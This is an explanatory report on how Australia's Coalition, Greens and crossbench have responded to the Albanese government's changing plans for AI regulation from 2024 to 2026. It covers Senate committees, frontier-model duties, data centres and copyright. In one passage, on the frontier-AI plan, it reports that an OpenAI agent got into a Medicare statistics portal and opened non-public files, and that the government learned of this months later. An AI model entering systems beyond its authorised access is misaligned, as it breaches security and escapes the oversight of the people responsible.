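# Greens, crossbench and Coalition positions on the Albanese government's AI regulation

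## What the government proposed, dropped and promised again

Australia has no single law that covers artificial intelligence (AI) across the whole economy. The Labor government of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in office since May 2022, has changed its mind about binding AI rules twice. In September 2024 it proposed legal duties for organisations that build or use AI in high-risk settings. By December 2025 it had decided to rely on existing laws instead. In July and November 2026 it promised new legislation, this time for large data centres and for companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier AI.

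Other parties have responded to each of these moves. The Coalition, an alliance of the Liberal and National parties, forms the Opposition under Angus Taylor. The Greens sit to Labor's left. In this report, "crossbench" means independents and small parties other than the Greens, including David Pocock, an independent senator for the Australian Capital Territory. Their positions all matter because Labor holds only 30 of the 76 Senate seats and cannot pass a bill there alone.

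### The 2024 proposal and its three options

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then the minister for industry and science, released a proposals paper titled *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. The paper proposed ten duties for developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them. A company would have had to manage risks through a documented process, test its system before release and monitor it afterwards, and ensure a human could step in. It would also have had to tell people when AI was involved in a decision about them, give them a way to challenge the outcome, and keep records that an outsider could check. The duties would have applied to high-risk uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants, where serious harm is likely enough that special legal duties seem justified.

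Husic's department left open which kind of law should carry the duties, and it asked the public to comment on three options.

- **Option 1** was to amend existing laws. Parliament would write the guardrails into privacy law, consumer law, medical device rules and so on, and each existing regulator would enforce its own portion. Businesses would deal with regulators they already know, but any use of AI that falls between two statutes would stay uncovered.
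- **Option 2** was framework legislation. One new law would define the guardrails and the key terms, and parliament would then amend other laws to apply them. Definitions would be consistent, but enforcement would still depend on the reach of the older laws.
- **Option 3** was a standalone AI Act, with its own definitions, duties and enforcement. It would close the gaps, at the price of some overlap with laws that already regulate the same conduct.

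Most of the later argument between the parties is a version of this choice.

### The 2024 Senate committee

The Senate had already begun its own inquiry on 26 March 2024, when it created the six-member Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (2024). Labor's Tony Sheldon was chair and David Shoebridge of the Greens was deputy chair. The other members were Lisa Darmanin of Labor, who replaced Fatima Payman in July 2024, James McGrath and Linda Reynolds of the Coalition, and Pocock. (The final report's membership page wrongly lists Reynolds, a Liberal, as Labor.) The government held two of the six seats, so it needed votes from outside Labor for a majority.

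In October 2024 the committee tabled an interim report with five recommendations on AI in electoral and political contexts. The Senate had already extended the inquiry to late November so that the committee could consider the US election. In *Introduction and background* (2024), the first chapter of the final report, the committee concluded that AI appeared not to have significantly affected that election. It noted that some of the more notable deceptions, such as fake videos of ballot fraud, involved no AI-generated content. It still reaffirmed its five recommendations because it expected disinformation campaigns to continue.

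The committee's final report followed in November 2024, after 245 public submissions and six hearings, with 13 recommendations. In Recommendation 1, the committee called for "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" on high-risk uses, in line with Option 3. In Recommendations 2 and 3, it proposed defining high risk through general principles and an open list of named uses, and it wanted the list to include general-purpose models such as large language models. Including them would have widened the law considerably, since it would have covered a model because of what it could do, regardless of how its buyer used it.

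The remaining ten covered particular fields:

- more support for Australian AI capability (4);
- workplaces, where the committee wanted the high-risk definition to include AI that affects people's rights at work, an extension of work health and safety law, and thorough consultation with workers and employers (5 to 7);
- copyright, where it wanted developers to disclose the copyrighted works in their training data and to license and pay for them, and wanted the government to look for a way to pay creators for commercial AI outputs (8 to 10);
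- automated decisions, where it wanted a right for individuals to request meaningful information about how such decisions are made, and a consistent legal framework for government agencies (11 and 12);
- a coordinated approach to the growth of AI infrastructure (13).

Only the Coalition senators responded to the final report with dissenting reports, which members use to reject some or all of a committee's conclusions. The Greens and Pocock filed additional comments, which accept the main conclusions and ask for more. Labor's senators therefore backed Option 3, along with the Greens and Pocock, in the same year that a Labor minister had proposed it as one possibility. Based on that record, it was reasonable in December 2024 to expect an AI Act.

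### The retreat to existing laws

After the May 2025 election, Albanese dropped Husic from the ministry, and Senator Tim Ayres took over industry and science. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, urged the government in an interim report to pause the mandatory guardrails until it had reviewed existing laws for gaps. The commission treated AI-specific regulation as a last resort. Husic, by now a backbencher, publicly argued for an economy-wide AI Act instead of amending existing laws one by one. His position showed that the idea still had some support inside Labor, but it did not change the government's course.

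In November 2025 Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, announced an AI Safety Institute to evaluate emerging AI capabilities and share what it learns (*Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*). On 2 December the government released the National AI Plan, which aimed to capture the economic opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. The plan contained no standalone AI Act. For safety, the government planned to rely on existing laws, adjusted where necessary, with advice from the new institute.

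The Australian Government (2026) tabled its formal reply to the 2024 Senate committee on 1 April 2026, after about 16 months. It grouped the recommendations into seven themes and responded by theme rather than to each recommendation. It listed Recommendation 1 among those it was addressing under AI safety and regulation, but neither accepted nor rejected it. In effect, the government refused Option 3 by writing that "established laws remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". The laws it named included privacy, online safety, consumer, workplace and anti-discrimination law.

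The government was more direct elsewhere in the same document. On automated decisions, it restated that it had accepted two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, the unlawful scheme that raised automated debts against welfare recipients, and that the Attorney-General's Department was drafting a framework. It had ruled out a copyright exception that would have let companies copy works for text and data mining, which they use to gather material for training models. The institute would have a budget of $29.8 million over four years and could test frontier models and advise ministers, but it "will not be a regulator". The government was also working with the states on principles for data centres, which it described as voluntary.

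### Binding rules return

Less than four months later, on 15 July 2026, Albanese promised a set of mandatory Australian AI Standards in a speech at the University of Sydney, *AI in Australia's interests* (2026). According to Australian Manufacturing's *PM Albanese sets out plan for Australian AI standards*, large AI data centres would come under a single national framework for planning, energy, water use and infrastructure. AAP reported that operators would have to underwrite new electricity generation, although Albanese gave few details.

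The speech's two other main parts were an Office of AI and copyright. The office would sit inside the prime minister's department and needed no vote in parliament. In *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?*, the law academic Rita Matulionyte (2026) described it as an immediate step. On copyright, Albanese said that artists "must retain ownership and control of their work", which Capital Brief called his clearest stance on the question so far. In April the government had only ruled out a new exception to copyright law. Albanese now promised legislation that would state the artists' position outright.

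Even so, the plan differed from the 2024 one. Albanese told the audience that the government did not aim to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because doing so could reduce investment in Australia. The government wanted a bill in parliament in early 2027. The communique *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026) records that National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets state and territory leaders, discussed the planned laws on 26 August. That month parliament also set up a joint committee on AI, whose members later split.

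A security breach pushed frontier companies to the centre of the plan. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files. Albanese disclosed the breach at a press conference in New York on 24 September (2026). He said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage and that the evidence showed no wider compromise of the agency's network, though the investigation was continuing. The delay in the government learning of the breach was arguably worse than the damage. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not find out until September, about three months after the breach happened.

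On 10 November, the day Albanese announced a regulator, the government released the recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place during development and deployment, and rapidly notify the government of incidents. The regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to comply. The Australian Council of Trade Unions, the national union body, strongly welcomed the plan and described the regulator as part of the AI Standards legislation that Albanese had promised in July.

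Criminal offences are further off. The government accepted all 18 of the reviewers' recommendations, but the relevant one was only to consider criminal penalties for egregious non-compliance, so accepting it does not commit the government to creating an offence.

The November plan would impose tougher duties than the 2024 proposal, but on far fewer companies. Husic's guardrails would have applied to the firm that built a high-risk system and also to a bank, hospital or employer that used it. The duties Albanese listed in November apply to frontier developers. They would place no new obligation on a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants, so they do little to meet the 2024 Senate committee's request about rights at work. However, a duty to report incidents quickly is well suited to the Medicare case, at least if the developer has noticed what its agent did.

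### What is law and what is only promised

As of early December 2026, the government has not introduced the AI Standards bill. The data centre rules, copyright provisions, regulator, model evaluations and incident reports are all still commitments, and a frontier AI company that ignored them would not break any AI-specific law.

General laws apply to AI, and parliament has changed a few of them. In August 2024 it amended the Criminal Code to make clear that the offences for sharing sexual material without consent cover material made or altered with AI. From 10 December 2026, under an amendment to the Privacy Act, organisations must explain in their privacy policies what kinds of substantially automated decisions they make and what personal information they use. This is much less than Recommendation 11, because people gain no right to ask how an organisation reached a decision about them.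 The Australian Government was still considering that right in its April reply. The government had also promised, but not yet legislated, a "digital duty of care" that would make technology companies responsible for preventing a range of online harms.

The AI Safety Institute and the Office of AI are real, but they exist by executive decision, and neither can fine anyone.

### The numbers in the Senate

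Labor controls the House of Representatives, so other parties can change or stop its bill only in the Senate. With all 76 senators voting, a bill needs 39 votes, because a tie defeats it. In May 2026 the Parliament of Australia (2026) listed 30 Labor senators, 27 from the Coalition, 10 Greens, four from the right-wing populist party One Nation, and five who sit alone: Pocock, Payman, Ralph Babet, Jacqui Lambie and Lidia Thorpe. In late November the Liberal senator Leah Blyth joined One Nation, as The Queenslander reported in *Liberal senator defects to One Nation* (2026). That leaves the Coalition with 26 and One Nation with five.

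| Labor's 30 votes plus | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (10) | 40 | Passes with one vote to spare |
| Coalition (26) | 56 | Passes easily |
| One Nation (5) and the five lone senators | 40 | Passes with one vote to spare |
| The five lone senators without One Nation | 35 | Fails |

Labor has two realistic partners in the Senate, the Greens and the Coalition. If both oppose a bill, Labor needs nine of the other ten senators, including at least four from One Nation. It is hard to picture an AI law that would satisfy Thorpe, Babet and One Nation.

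Labor and the Greens can pass a bill they agree on without Pocock's vote, unless exactly two of their senators cross the floor. Crossbenchers have more leverage over amendments and inquiries. The Coalition and the Greens together have 36 votes, so with any three crossbenchers they can amend a government bill or set up a Senate committee against Labor's wishes. But the House can send the amendments back. A private bill from the Greens or Pocock cannot become law unless Labor lets it through the House.

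Having two possible partners also strengthens Labor's negotiating position. If the Greens demand too broad a law, or the Coalition too narrow a one, Labor can negotiate with the other instead.

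## The Coalition: existing laws first, a new Act as a last resort

The Coalition's votes would easily carry an AI law through the Senate, so it matters how much regulation it would accept. Its position has changed under three leaders. In November 2024, under Peter Dutton, Coalition senators would accept a standalone AI Act only to fill gaps that amending existing laws could not. In August 2025, under Sussan Ley, a shadow minister said Australia needed no new laws. In November 2026, under Angus Taylor, the Coalition joined Labor in a parliamentary committee's call for a safety regulator and a new way to pay artists whose work trains AI models. In each period, shadow ministers and senators, rather than the leader, made most of the Coalition's statements on AI regulation.

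### Under Dutton: delay, then a dissent

When Ed Husic released the guardrails paper in September 2024, the Coalition complained first about the pace. In a joint statement, Paul Fletcher, the shadow minister for the digital economy, and David Coleman, the shadow communications minister, called Labor's approach "meandering and indecisive" (Fletcher and Coleman 2024). They pointed out that Labor had announced an expert advisory group in February and seven months later had managed only "yet another discussion paper". They wanted the government to start making decisions, but they did not say which of Husic's three options it should choose. Their most specific concern was about skills, as Australia was producing fewer than 200 PhDs in AI a year.

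James McGrath and Linda Reynolds, the Coalition members of the 2024 Senate committee, gave a much fuller answer. They dissented from the interim report about elections in October 2024 and from the final report in November. In the November *Dissenting report*, they replied to all 13 final recommendations and opposed only one outright.

| Committee's recommendation | Reply of McGrath and Reynolds |
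|---|---|
| 1. Standalone AI Act for high-risk uses | Not necessarily opposed, but only as a last resort |
| 2. Define high risk by principles and an open list | No need for a list if the principles are robust |
| 3. Put general-purpose models on the list | Same answer |
| 4. More support for Australian AI capability | Important, but no commitment to more support |
| 5. Count AI that affects rights at work as high-risk | Opposed |
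| 6. Extend work health and safety law to AI | Supported, for "legitimate" risks only |
| 7. Consult workers and employers on further rules | Supported, if businesses need not consult staff about their own use of AI |
| 8. Keep consulting creative workers about the use of their work | Opposed to breaches of copyright; no view on the consultation |
| 9. Make developers disclose and pay for copyrighted training data | Developers should be open; no legal duty proposed |
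| 10. Consult on a way to pay creators for commercial AI outputs | Supported |
| 11. Right to information about automated decisions | No final position until a government consultation ends |
| 12. Legal framework for automated decisions by government | Noted the same consultation; rules should fit any high-risk guardrails |
| 13. Coordinate the growth of AI infrastructure | Supported |

On Recommendation 1, the two senators proposed that Parliament amend existing laws first and pass an AI Act only for what those amendments could not cover. In the terms of Husic's paper, this is Option 1 with Option 3 as a fallback. The senators drew on submissions from the Financial Services Council, the Governance Institute of Australia and the technology industry group DIGI, all of which had pointed to rules already in force. They mainly argued that an AI Act would "invariably infringe on private sector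 productivity" at a time when productivity was barely growing.

This is a coherent position, and the Productivity Commission took a similar one the following year. But McGrath and Reynolds gave no test for deciding that amendments to existing laws had failed, so a Coalition government could put off an AI Act indefinitely and still say it was following the policy.

McGrath and Reynolds were firmer about work. In reply to Recommendation 5, on rights at work, they wrote that not "all uses of AI by 'people at work'" should count as high-risk. That is true, but the committee's proposal was narrower than that. Drafting an email with a chatbot doesn't affect anyone's rights at work, but a system that decides who gets shifts can. The senators also cited a forecast that AI could create 200,000 jobs and add up to $115 billion a year to the economy. The forecast came from evidence given by an executive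 at Microsoft, which sells AI.

McGrath and Reynolds's support for extending work health and safety law was narrower than it looks in the table. The Victorian Trades Hall Council, a union body, had told the committee that monitoring keystrokes and emails was "dehumanising". McGrath and Reynolds cited this claim as an example of an overly liberal description of workplace risk. Their version of the extension would probably not cover most surveillance of staff.

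On copyright, McGrath and Reynolds sounded closer to the committee's majority. They wrote that when the committee asked Meta, Amazon and Google whether they had trained models on copyrighted works, the companies gave no answer, said that nobody could build a model without such works, or said that they had used too much data to know. The senators backed work on a scheme to pay creators, but on disclosure they only called on developers to be upfront. Companies that would not answer a Senate committee seem unlikely to respond to that call.

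### Elections and free speech

The senators changed their position on labelling AI-generated election content within about a month. The interim recommendations included voluntary codes for watermarking AI-generated content and recording its origin. In their October *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds did not oppose the codes in principle, but wanted to see how the United States handled AI after its election. They opposed the codes in November. By then they had agreed with the rest of the committee that AI had little effect on the US result, and had concluded that it was unlikely to be an imminent risk to Australian democracy.

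Their best argument was about the government's Electoral Communications Bill 2024, which would have required a notice on any electoral advertisement, leaflet or fridge magnet that was "substantially or entirely created or modified using digital technology". The bill listed AI as a digital technology but defined neither term. Read broadly, the rule could cover predictive text and routine photo adjustments. Campaigners would then put the notice on everything to be safe, so voters would learn nothing from it.

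This is a good objection to the bill but a much weaker one to the voluntary codes, because a party that left off a label would break no law and so would have little reason to label everything. A label also doesn't stop anyone from publishing. The free-speech argument is stronger against Labor's planned laws on truth in political advertising, because an official would have to rule on what was true. McGrath and Reynolds objected in both dissents to tying AI election rules to those laws. In October they wrote that it was up to the public to separate truth from opinion, and that the government should not prohibit false statements.

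They reserved their position in October but agreed in November that any mandatory guardrails should also apply to AI in elections. So they were willing to accept binding rules on AI in politics, provided the rules did not restrict speech.

### Security risks without an amendment

McGrath and Reynolds described the risks of AI more strongly than their remedy would suggest. They called the threat to cyber security and privacy "unprecedented" and warned that large language models could leak personal information from their training data. They noted that Meta had not answered questions about whether it trained its model on private Messenger and WhatsApp messages. Citing the Department of Home Affairs, they added that foreign actors could use AI trained on Australians' personal data to target them, and that criminals could use it for scams and phishing.

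They then called the government's "complete inaction" on AI policy "a disgrace". Among other evidence, they cited the industry department's admission in January 2024 that existing laws did not adequately prevent harms from AI.

The Coalition senators were wrong to accuse the government of complete inaction, since their own dissent discussed the guardrails paper, a consultation on automated decisions and the electoral bill. An accusation of slowness would have been easier to defend, and it seems stronger in hindsight because the government did not answer the committee until April 2026.

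Senators McGrath and Reynolds could consistently demand action and prefer amending existing laws to passing a new Act, but they named no amendment that would address the security risks they listed. They mentioned the Corporations Act, the Privacy Act and the Australian Consumer Law as laws that could be adapted, without saying what parliament should change in any of them to stop a model from leaking personal data. The list of laws came from the Governance Institute, which had only recommended reviewing how well such laws were working.

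The approach is weaker still against foreign attackers, because a hostile intelligence service will not comply with Australian privacy law however parliament amends it. Duties on the companies that build the models, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and securing their systems, could help more. The committee's third recommendation, to list general-purpose models as high-risk, was a step towards such duties. McGrath and Reynolds replied that a list was unnecessary, but did not say whether their own principles would cover the models that worried them.

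### Under Ley: "We don't need new laws"

Dutton lost the May 2025 election and Ley became leader. In August, days after the Productivity Commission urged the government to pause the guardrails, the Coalition took a harder line. "We don't need new laws," Andrew Bragg, the shadow productivity minister, told The Guardian (*Labor under pressure on plans to regulate AI*, 2025). He said the government should first ask regulators how well they were enforcing existing laws. Bragg said AI "might be the only free kick we get on productivity", and he feared that Australia would waste it by over-regulating.

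McGrath and Reynolds had expected parliament to amend some laws, but under Bragg's position it would amend few, if any, at least until regulators had reported back.

Bragg also wanted Labor to give the industry certainty, and had a fair point that the government's position was confusing. Husic had planned a standalone AI Act. Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister for productivity, favoured a light touch, and the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, wanted a "sensible middle path". Tim Ayres, the new industry minister, had not ruled legislation in or out. But a clear statute of the kind Husic planned would also give companies certainty, and would be harder for the next minister to reverse.

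Julian Leeser, the shadow attorney-general and arts spokesperson, took up the other half of the 2024 position, arguing that companies should pay artists for commercial use of their work online, as they would have to anywhere else. He accused Labor of having no plan to protect artists. The Productivity Commission had just suggested an exception to copyright law for text and data mining. The government replied that it had no plans to change copyright law, so the two sides' positions on the exception were close.

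The National AI Plan of December 2025 then brought Labor close to the Coalition on the larger question too. The government chose to rely on existing laws and adjust them where necessary, which was roughly the first step McGrath and Reynolds had proposed. The Coalition could still complain about delay but could no longer easily accuse Labor of rushing into an AI Act.

### Under Taylor: the joint committee

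Taylor replaced Ley in February 2026. By August the Coalition's spokespeople on AI were Andrew Hastie (industry and sovereign capability), Jonno Duniam (home affairs) and Aaron Violi (whose portfolios included the digital economy and cyber security). Their main initiative revived an old proposal.

Some years earlier, James McGrath had moved for a joint select committee on AI, with members from both houses, to look at jobs, productivity and national security and to explore possible legislation. In an undated statement, he said that Labor and the Greens had voted the motion down and accused them of sticking "their head in a bucket of sand". He also complained that the two parties were not open to an inquiry at all, so the vote probably took place before March 2024, when the Senate set up its own AI inquiry.

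Labor agreed to the idea in August 2026, and both houses set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August. In *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) welcomed the government's support for "the Opposition's initiative". The statement, which Taylor did not sign, described AI as a moral, strategic and economic challenge. It did not say whether AI required new laws, but left the committee to examine whether existing laws were adequate.

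According to a briefing by lawyers at Clayton Utz, the committee had 13 areas to cover, including national security, productivity, living standards, control over Australian data, and the use of Australian creative work to train models. In *From patchwork to playbook*, Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) also noted that the government had already ruled out a single economy-wide framework. The committee could still have recommended one, but with little prospect of success.

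Submissions to the committee closed on 14 September, 25 days after it was formed, and its final report was due on 30 November. The 2024 Senate committee had taken about eight months. A petition on the campaign site GetUp complained that Labor and the Coalition dominated the membership and that Kate Chaney was the only independent. Its author suspected that the two parties had already settled the findings. The short deadline is weak evidence for that, since the government wanted a bill in early 2027 and the committee had to report before then to be useful.

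Labor's Jo Briskey chaired the committee and Duniam was deputy chair. By early October, members had questioned US technology executives, including Jason Kwon of OpenAI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wrote in *The Guardian* on 7 October that it was "disappointing" that they had not asked Kwon harder questions. Two weeks later, Walsh appeared as a witness. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) recounts that Duniam demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied the tough questions in advance.

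On 13 October the committee sent Albanese an open letter with early advice. Members asked the government to change copyright settings so that Australian creators would be paid and keep control of their work. They also wanted more investment in AI infrastructure, and closer oversight of government systems to reduce the risk of data breaches. Duniam warned that Australia had limited time to stop big technology companies or foreign powers from dictating terms to it. A year earlier, Bragg had instead emphasised the danger of too much regulation at home.

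David Pocock said that the prime minister's office had checked a draft of the letter before it went out. According to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026), the news agency AAP saw a marked-up copy in which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some passages. Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was working independently. Even if they were right, the letter is a less useful guide to what the Coalition would have asked for by itself, because Duniam had put the Coalition's name to advice that the government had apparently already read and commented on.

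### What Labor and the Coalition agreed

The committee released its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, by 24 November. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that its members supported an AI safety regulator, which Albanese had announced two weeks earlier, and a permanent parliamentary committee to follow the technology. They also wanted a copyright mechanism to make it easier for creators to get paid when companies train models on their work, with penalties for companies that do not comply.

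They also supported building data centres and training frontier models in Australia, subject to conditions. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* lists national standards for energy and water use, computing capacity reserved for domestic users, and conditions on the companies that train advanced models. Much of this follows the plan Albanese set out in July. The reserved capacity also suits the Coalition's interest in sovereignty, because Australian users would get computing capacity from the data centres as well as the construction work.

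Both sides had moved since 2024. The Coalition had accepted a new regulator, which Bragg's "no new laws" position would have ruled out. It can reconcile this with its older "last resort" policy because no existing Australian law makes a frontier company submit its models for independent evaluation, and the November duties would apply to only a small number of firms. Labor had settled for less on workplace issues than its senators sought in 2024. The 2026 committee recommended that the government encourage employers to consult staff before introducing AI tools, which is compatible with McGrath and Reynolds's earlier opposition to forcing businesses to consult.

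The support in the committee report does not bind the Coalition's party room, which has no bill to vote on yet. It is also easier to support a regulator in principle than to agree on the size of its fines or which companies it should cover.

The Coalition has been most consistent on copyright. McGrath and Reynolds supported work on payment for creators in 2024, Leeser argued for payment in 2025, and the joint committee recommended it in 2026. Yet Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reports that the music industry, whose artists these payments are meant to help, still opposed any change to the law. A payment scheme can leave artists worse off if it also takes away their right to refuse, because a company could then use a song against its owner's wishes by paying the set rate. Whether this scheme would do so depends on its design. The outcome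 also matters to AI companies. Anthropic had said that its investment in Australia would depend on certainty about copyright, according to SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan* (2026).

Pocock rejected the major parties' "bipartisan approach" in a 69-page dissent, which CPA's *Pocock*, an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, summarises.

There was some unease inside the Coalition as well. Andrew McLachlan, a Liberal senator from South Australia, wanted compensation for artists considered individually, because an industry-wide arrangement could be hard to make fair. EconoTimes' *Australian Senator Urges Artist Rights and Biodiversity Safeguards in AI Push* (2026) relays these remarks from a *Guardian* article of 15 November, about a week before the committee's report came out. McLachlan has a point, since a flat rate would treat a bestselling novelist and a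 little-known poet alike. But individual assessment would be slow and expensive when a model has learned from millions of works, and the poet might spend more on the claim than it was worth.

McLachlan also warned that data centres should not damage biodiversity, saying, "I choose real forests over virtual ones." This view puts the senator closer to the Greens and Pocock than to Bragg, at least on where to build, but it would not endanger a bill that Labor and the Coalition both supported.

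## The Greens: an AI Act, an AI minister and a pause on data centres

The Greens would regulate AI more widely than either Labor or the Coalition. David Shoebridge, a senator for New South Wales, argues for a standalone AI Act and a minister to oversee it. He became party leader in late September 2026 after Larissa Waters stepped down because of ill health, according to Michael West's *Greens reveal new leader after former head steps down* (2026). Sarah Hanson-Young, a South Australian senator and the party's spokesperson on communications and the environment, leads a campaign to stop new data centres until parliament passes rules for them.

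### Shoebridge's four additions in 2024

As deputy chair of the 2024 Senate committee, Shoebridge accepted its call for an AI Act covering high-risk uses. In his additional comments for the Australian Greens, he complained that this focus left out mainstream uses, "many of which are positive but none of which are without risk".

He had a point, since rules for hiring or lending software would not cover a chatbot that someone talks to every night for company. But the committee also wanted general-purpose models on the high-risk list, and that would probably have covered the model behind the chatbot. Shoebridge did not say what duties he would attach to everyday uses that the list still left out.

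Shoebridge added four recommendations. The broadest was that the government start consulting on a national AI strategy covering investment, the workforce, environmental goals and "sovereign capacity", meaning Australia's ability to develop its own AI. He condemned the National AI Plan that the government published about a year later, so he evidently saw little value in a strategy without binding rules.

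Many witnesses and submissions had described companies reinterpreting existing contracts, some of them older than generative AI, as permission to train models on creative work or copy a performer's voice. Shoebridge also recommended regulatory guidance against using contracts unfairly in this way. This is a mild remedy because guidance would not cancel a contract, so a voice actor who had signed away the rights to a recording would still have to argue about what the agreement meant.

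His most demanding proposal was that the government ensure computers made decisions without human intervention only where the people affected would be "better off". Robodebt would have failed this test because a debt notice does not make its recipient better off, whereas an automatic rebate would pass. In practice, an agency could automate approvals but would need a person to make refusals. This goes well beyond the committee's proposed right to information. However, an agency could arguably comply by having an official confirm hundreds of refusals a day without reading them. Shoebridge did not say whether banks and insurers would have to follow the same rule.

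He wanted a roadmap for data centres that included new building standards, incentives to use renewable energy, recycling of water and hardware, and reports on each centre's lifetime environmental impact. The Greens were not yet calling for a pause on construction.

### An Act without a draft bill

The Greens proposed a new regulator at the 2025 election. The Parliamentary Budget Office's *Summary of proposal* describes an Independent Regulator of Digital Rights, starting on 1 July 2026, which would require a "Digital Rights Impact Assessment" for any AI technology that can negatively affect the public. Almost any AI product could meet that description, so the proposal would have dealt with Shoebridge's complaint about everyday uses but created a great deal of paperwork. He has since called for an AI Safety Commission and an "independent AI regulator", without explaining whether these are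 the same body.

The demand for an AI Act moved to the front once Labor began to back away from one. On the petition page Australian Greens' *Protect Australians From AI*, the party calls on the government to pass a "comprehensive AI Act" and to:

- stop dangerous AI before companies release it;
- ban technology companies from taking creative work and make them pay creators fairly;
- let people decide whether companies train AI on their personal information, and let them turn off AI in apps and devices;
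- ensure that people know how and why AI made a decision about their job, loan or freedom;
- require consultation with workers before AI enters a workplace, and help with retraining where they need it;
- make large technology companies disclose and cut the carbon footprint of their data centres.

The page lists demands but has no draft bill. It does not define dangerous AI, set penalties or specify who would enforce the rules. It is also unclear whether the Greens would put all of these demands in one Act or leave some to copyright and privacy law.

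The missing detail matters most for the promise to stop dangerous AI before its release. A regulator could license each system, which would be slow and expensive, or companies could test their own products and keep the results for inspection, which is closer to what Ed Husic proposed in 2024. Shoebridge was a little more specific at a technology conference in August 2025, where he wanted the law to require "a degree of rigour and testing" before AI spread further, particularly in government and financial services (Startup Daily, *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans*, 2025).

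At the same conference, Dave Lemphers, who runs the Australian AI company Maincode, predicted that any AI law would be either too broad to apply or too narrow to affect his business. The Greens cannot really answer this objection until they publish some clauses of their proposed Act.

On AI at work, the Greens' petition asks employers to talk to workers first, which would not by itself let workers refuse. This is less than the union veto that James Paterson, a Coalition shadow minister, warned against that month.

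### The dispute over existing laws

The Productivity Commission made the main case against an AI Act in August 2025. Startup Daily reports that the commission called AI laws "a last resort", given the technology's potential economic benefits. If a bank discriminates against a borrower, it breaks the law whether an employee or a model made the decision. On this reasoning, a second law against the same conduct would add costs for the bank and little protection for the borrower.

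Shoebridge replied the same week in the Australian Greens' *Productivity report fails community and culture by listening only to big business* (2025). He accused the commission of relying on "overly optimistic financial projections" and said its report read like a wish list from Amazon, Google and Apple. He also objected that the commission had put company profits ahead of people's right to refuse to let their data be used in AI training, and had treated a right to have personal data deleted (a "right to be forgotten") as too expensive.

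His better argument was about data. Enforcing existing law more firmly does not help someone who has no legal right to refuse. Secret decisions raise a similar problem, because a job applicant can hardly complain about biased software without knowing that an employer used it. Both are gaps in the law, which the commission was willing to look for. But parliament could fix them by amending the Privacy Act, so they do not show that Australia needs a standalone Act.

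The argument for a separate Act is stronger on testing before release. Privacy and discrimination laws mostly deal with harm after it happens, and no existing regulator has the job of checking a general-purpose model before it goes on sale.

Shoebridge also warned that Australia was becoming "AI's wild west" while Europe, Canada and the UK built proper AI laws. Only the European example was accurate, because Canada's AI bill had lapsed when its parliament was prorogued in January 2025 and the British government had not introduced an AI bill.

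Tim Ayres, the industry minister, spoke at the August conference the day after Shoebridge called the government's retreat "reckless" and "incredibly dangerous", but declined to respond directly. He said that regulation "requires precision and the capacity to meet individual harms", and that the government would take its time to develop an Australian approach. In its April 2026 reply to the Senate committee, the Australian Government compared AI to electricity, another general-purpose technology. The comparison supports the Greens' position almost as well, because Australia has dedicated safety rules and regulators for electrical wiring and supply, even though it has no single law for everything people do with electricity.

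By the time the government released the National AI Plan in December 2025, Shoebridge had given up on persuading Ayres. Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor’s National AI Plan mixed* quotes him calling the new AI Safety Institute a "toothless tiger" and accusing Labor of abandoning the guardrails "under the guise of a delay". He thought it made no sense to ban children from social media to protect their mental health while allowing unregulated AI agents.

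Ayres defended the institute by saying it would analyse new models, identify risks and work with bodies that already had powers, including the police, financial regulators and the eSafety Commissioner. That would help where one of those bodies had a law to enforce, but if the institute found a dangerous model that broke no existing law, it could only advise the government to act.

### Data centres

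Hanson-Young's campaign grew out of the government's dealings with AI companies. On 1 April 2026, the government reached an agreement with Anthropic, and she demanded the details that day in the Australian Greens' *Government must not sell out Australian artists and environment* (2026). Six weeks later, the Greens persuaded the Senate to hold an inquiry, which she chairs.

The Australian Senate's *Artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026) has three terms of reference: whether existing regulation can manage the growth of data centres, including under deals between the government and global AI companies; the effects on communities, industries, the environment, water and energy; and any related matters. The Senate took submissions until 26 June and set 16 November as the reporting date. The lawyers Mansour, Thomas and colleagues (2026) called the inquiry "short and sharp on paper, but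 expansive in scope" in *Watts on the line*.

Hanson-Young called for a moratorium on new data centres without waiting for the evidence. On 17 July, two days after Anthony Albanese promised national rules for data centres, she welcomed the rules but wanted a pause on approving and building new "hyperscale" centres, the very large ones that big technology companies use, until the rules became law. In the Australian Greens' *Greens call for Moratorium on Data Centre building* (2026), she said that more than 90 data centres were already in the pipeline.

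She argues that AI is "the new extractive industry". As with gas, she says, foreign companies take a country's resources cheaply and become too powerful to regulate. For AI, those resources are electricity, water, land and Australian creative work. In an article for The Point in September, she wrote that data centres planned by the company Firmus would become Tasmania's largest consumer of energy. She also wanted the new laws to apply "retrospectively to existing and approved projects".

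If new laws did apply to existing data centres, a pause would be less necessary, because the government could make operators pay for new power generation after they had built. But a later law cannot easily move a data centre away from a town that is short of water. The strongest case for a pause is therefore about location, and a pause covering only sensitive sites might achieve much of what Hanson-Young wants.

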